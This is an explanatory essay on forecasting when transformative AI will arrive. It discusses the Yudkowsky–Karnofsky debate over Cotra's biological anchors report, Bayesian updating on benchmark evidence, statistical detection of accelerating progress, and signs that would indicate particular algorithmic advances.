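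The errors should also be mostly in one direction. Researchers rarely forget how to do things, so the compute needed to build AI with the most efficient known method falls over time. Cotra's report allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that if AI arrived in 2040, its developers would probably have found a different approach, not a faster version of the one in the report. At Cotra's rate, methods would have become only about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021, so someone in 2021 could have matched any modern system with 2006 methods and 50 times the compute. Yudkowsky found that implication absurd.

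Yudkowsky also objected to forecasters who respond to such problems by widening their range of dates. If the median comes from a bad calculation, a wider range around it is still centered on the wrong date. The same objection applies to jumps, because splitting a trend into drift and jumps changes the forecast's median and shape as well as its width.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Cotra's biological anchors report, defended the report's method as a way to set a rough upper bound on AI timelines. The argument is that by the time one known route to transformative AI becomes affordable, someone will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Cotra making this argument in the original report. Cotra thought the report's dates were somewhat too late for this reason, but still used them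 as a central estimate because other considerations, such as the time needed to build datasets and test systems, favored later dates. Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms of the method but still finds it useful for setting a bound.

In the illustrative jump-and-drift forecast, the bound is 6.8 years. If current methods can work at all, jumps can only make the date earlier.

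Yudkowsky answered that current methods might not work at all. He suspected that scaling up GPT-3 would stop improving it at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. If so, no amount of compute would produce AGI without a new idea, and the calculation wouldn't set an upper bound. Cotra's report partly allowed for this. According to a commenter on Karnofsky's reply, Cotra gave a 10% chance that no realistic amount of compute would be enough with the ideas of 2020. This is the same kind of weight as the 30% in the illustrative mixture. With a weight of 10% and a rate of 0.1 a year, 4% of the probability would lie beyond ten years and 1% beyond twenty.

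Results since then mostly support Karnofsky on this point. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model, scores 2.09, almost halfway between them. Scaling clearly didn't stop at GPT-4, though GPT-4.5 isn't an exact test of Yudkowsky's prediction because it also had better data and methods than GPT-3.

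In his retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander argues that Cotra's forecast date was too late mainly because her report underestimated steady progress. The report assumed effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Most of the difference was in algorithms, which improved threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold. Cotra had distinguished steady improvement from breakthroughs that make something feasible for the first time, but had done little research on either. She based the steady rate mostly on one paper about image recognition.

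An error in the assumed steady rate of progress can change a forecast much more than leaving out a jump. Alexander describes the distance in Cotra's forecast as about 12 orders of magnitude. Covering it takes 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold, a difference of about ten years. A single hundredfold jump would shorten the slower path by 3.6 years. Forecasters who focus only on breakthroughs may therefore miss a larger source of error, though the measured rate of algorithmic progress may already include gains from discoveries such as reasoning models.

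Alexander thinks the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected hasn't happened yet, and he considers reasoning models too small a change to count. But he credits Yudkowsky with a sound argument for earlier dates, which was that either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better before 2050. So far it looks like the former. Karnofsky could be right about the bound and Yudkowsky right that the median was too late, because a forecaster can't tell from a bound how much earlier the real date will be.

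### How new evidence should change the weights

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one hypothesis over another. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the second is true. The forecaster multiplies the old odds by this ratio to get the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 30% probability that a breakthrough is required means odds of 3 to 7. Suppose a forecaster thinks the near-human improvement with practice on EBR-bench, a board game test, was three times as likely if current methods are enough as it was if a breakthrough is required. The odds then fall to 1 to 7, or a probability of 12.5%, and the probability of a timeline longer than ten years falls from 11% to 5%. The ratio of three is illustrative, and someone who thinks a single text-based game is weak evidence about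 learning a job should use a ratio closer to one.

Forecasters can double count evidence here too. Models also did well on the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. Treating that as separate evidence, with another ratio of three, would lower the weight to under 5%. But both results may come from the same improvement in taking notes and reasoning over them, so the second should count only for what it adds to the first.

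*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes a more direct test that Kokotajlo wanted to see. It would measure how quickly AI improves as it spends longer on a task, whether that speed has risen across models, and how far that speed is from the human level. Kokotajlo thought the answer could change the forecast a lot in either direction. EBR-bench now provides part of the answer for ten plays of one game, but a job lasts much longer.

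Missed dates are also evidence about whether a breakthrough is required. Suppose a forecaster thought AI had a 70% chance of reaching a milestone by a certain year if current methods are enough, and a 40% chance if a breakthrough is required. Missing the milestone was then twice as likely if a breakthrough is required (60%) as if current methods are enough (30%). If the year passes without the milestone, a forecaster who had put a 30% weight on needing a breakthrough would raise it to 46%.

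After three years without a jump, effective compute in the illustrative jump-and-drift forecast has grown by 2.6 orders of magnitude instead of the baseline's 3.2, and the no-jump date is still 3.8 years away. Extending the smooth trend of 1.08 orders a year from that point would put the date 3.1 years away. If the arrival rate is known, a jump is as likely in the next year as in any other, however long it has been since the last one.

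In practice nobody knows the rate, so each year without a jump should lower the estimate. With two jumps in 11 years, the mean rate under the Jeffreys prior was 0.23 a year. After three more years without a jump, it would be 2.5/14, or 0.18, and the chance of at least one jump in the following five years would fall from 61% to 53%. The change is modest because three years without a jump are common at most plausible rates, so they don't show that progress has become smooth.

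### How quickly an acceleration becomes visible

Single benchmarks are a poor way to detect an acceleration, since a model can suddenly master one test without improving much elsewhere. The "Rosetta Stone" method of Ho and colleagues combines many benchmarks. It fits two connected straight lines to the capability of the best models over time, with the change of slope at the date that gives the best fit. The method defines an acceleration as a second slope at least twice the first.

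Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which they knew the right answer. When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Noise made the largest difference. Raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

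In simulations without any acceleration, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.38, or 2.6, which would raise a forecaster's probability of an acceleration from 10% to 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

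On real data, the method found a 1.95-fold acceleration in April 2024, just below the threshold for raising an alarm. OpenAI released the first reasoning model five months later, so either something else contributed to the acceleration or the method can't date a change very precisely. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by a similar amount in 2024, which makes it more likely that the change was real.

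People following the trend noticed little change at first when reasoning models arrived. A straight line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the best models over the following year, even though reasoning models set every new record in that period.

A larger jump should be easier to see. On the Rosetta Stone scale, a hundredfold gain in efficiency equals about 0.77 points, or 1.4 years of progress at the average pace of 0.55 points a year. When Ho and colleagues made their comparison, the ten best models were all within about 0.2 points of one another, so a model 0.77 points ahead would be obvious as soon as outsiders tested it. But they would need several more releases to tell whether the pace of progress had increased.

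Benchmark scores come too late to warn anyone before a jump affects AI progress. The longest delay comes before anyone outside the company can test the model. OpenAI may have worked on reasoning models for 9 to 20 months before releasing one. Detecting the jump after release adds two or three months, for a total of about one to two years. By then the company has already used the discovery, and competitors may be only months from copying it.

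### Signs of each kind of advance

More specific signs could give an earlier warning of an acceleration or help explain it afterward. None of the signs below is conclusive, because ordinary progress could produce many of them.

| Sign | Advance it would suggest | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained on a trillion tokens matches one trained on ten trillion, with no extra compute | Better learning from text | Cleaner or synthetic text |
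| Models keep improving over dozens of plays of several unfamiliar games, as people do | Better learning within a session | Better note-taking, or games similar to the training environments |
| A deployed model learns a new job from a few thousand pages and keeps its other skills | Continual learning | The job was already familiar from training |
| AI companies buy far fewer expert examples for each new skill | Better learning from demonstrations | Customers supply the data instead |
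| Researchers correctly rank untried design changes before training any of them | Useful understanding of networks | They rank only changes similar to known ones |
| A fix for a defect found inside a network keeps its advantage when compute rises 100-fold | Interpretability-driven design | Trial and error supplied the important part of the fix |
| A company moves interpretability researchers into pretraining and stops publishing their work | Private progress on design | Commercial secrecy or a reorganization |

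These signs should change different parts of a forecast. The third would mean that one of the most plausible missing abilities had arrived, so forecasters should put much less weight on the possibility that a breakthrough is still required. It might not be evidence of better compute efficiency, because a model could learn a job from a few pages by using an enormous amount of computation. The first sign would be a tenfold gain in both data and compute efficiency, and whether that counts as a jump depends on how quickly they were already improving.

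The fifth sign would justify a higher drift or arrival rate even before any large gain appeared, because researchers who can predict which changes will help need fewer failed experiments. The sign would be especially informative if the researchers published their ranking before training the models. An explanation written after a successful run is much weaker evidence, since people can usually find a plausible reason for a result they already know.

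Information about the resources used would help with almost every row. If Anthropic published the compute and number of tokens for each point on its loss curve, forecasters could distinguish better methods from bigger training runs without waiting for benchmark trends to change.
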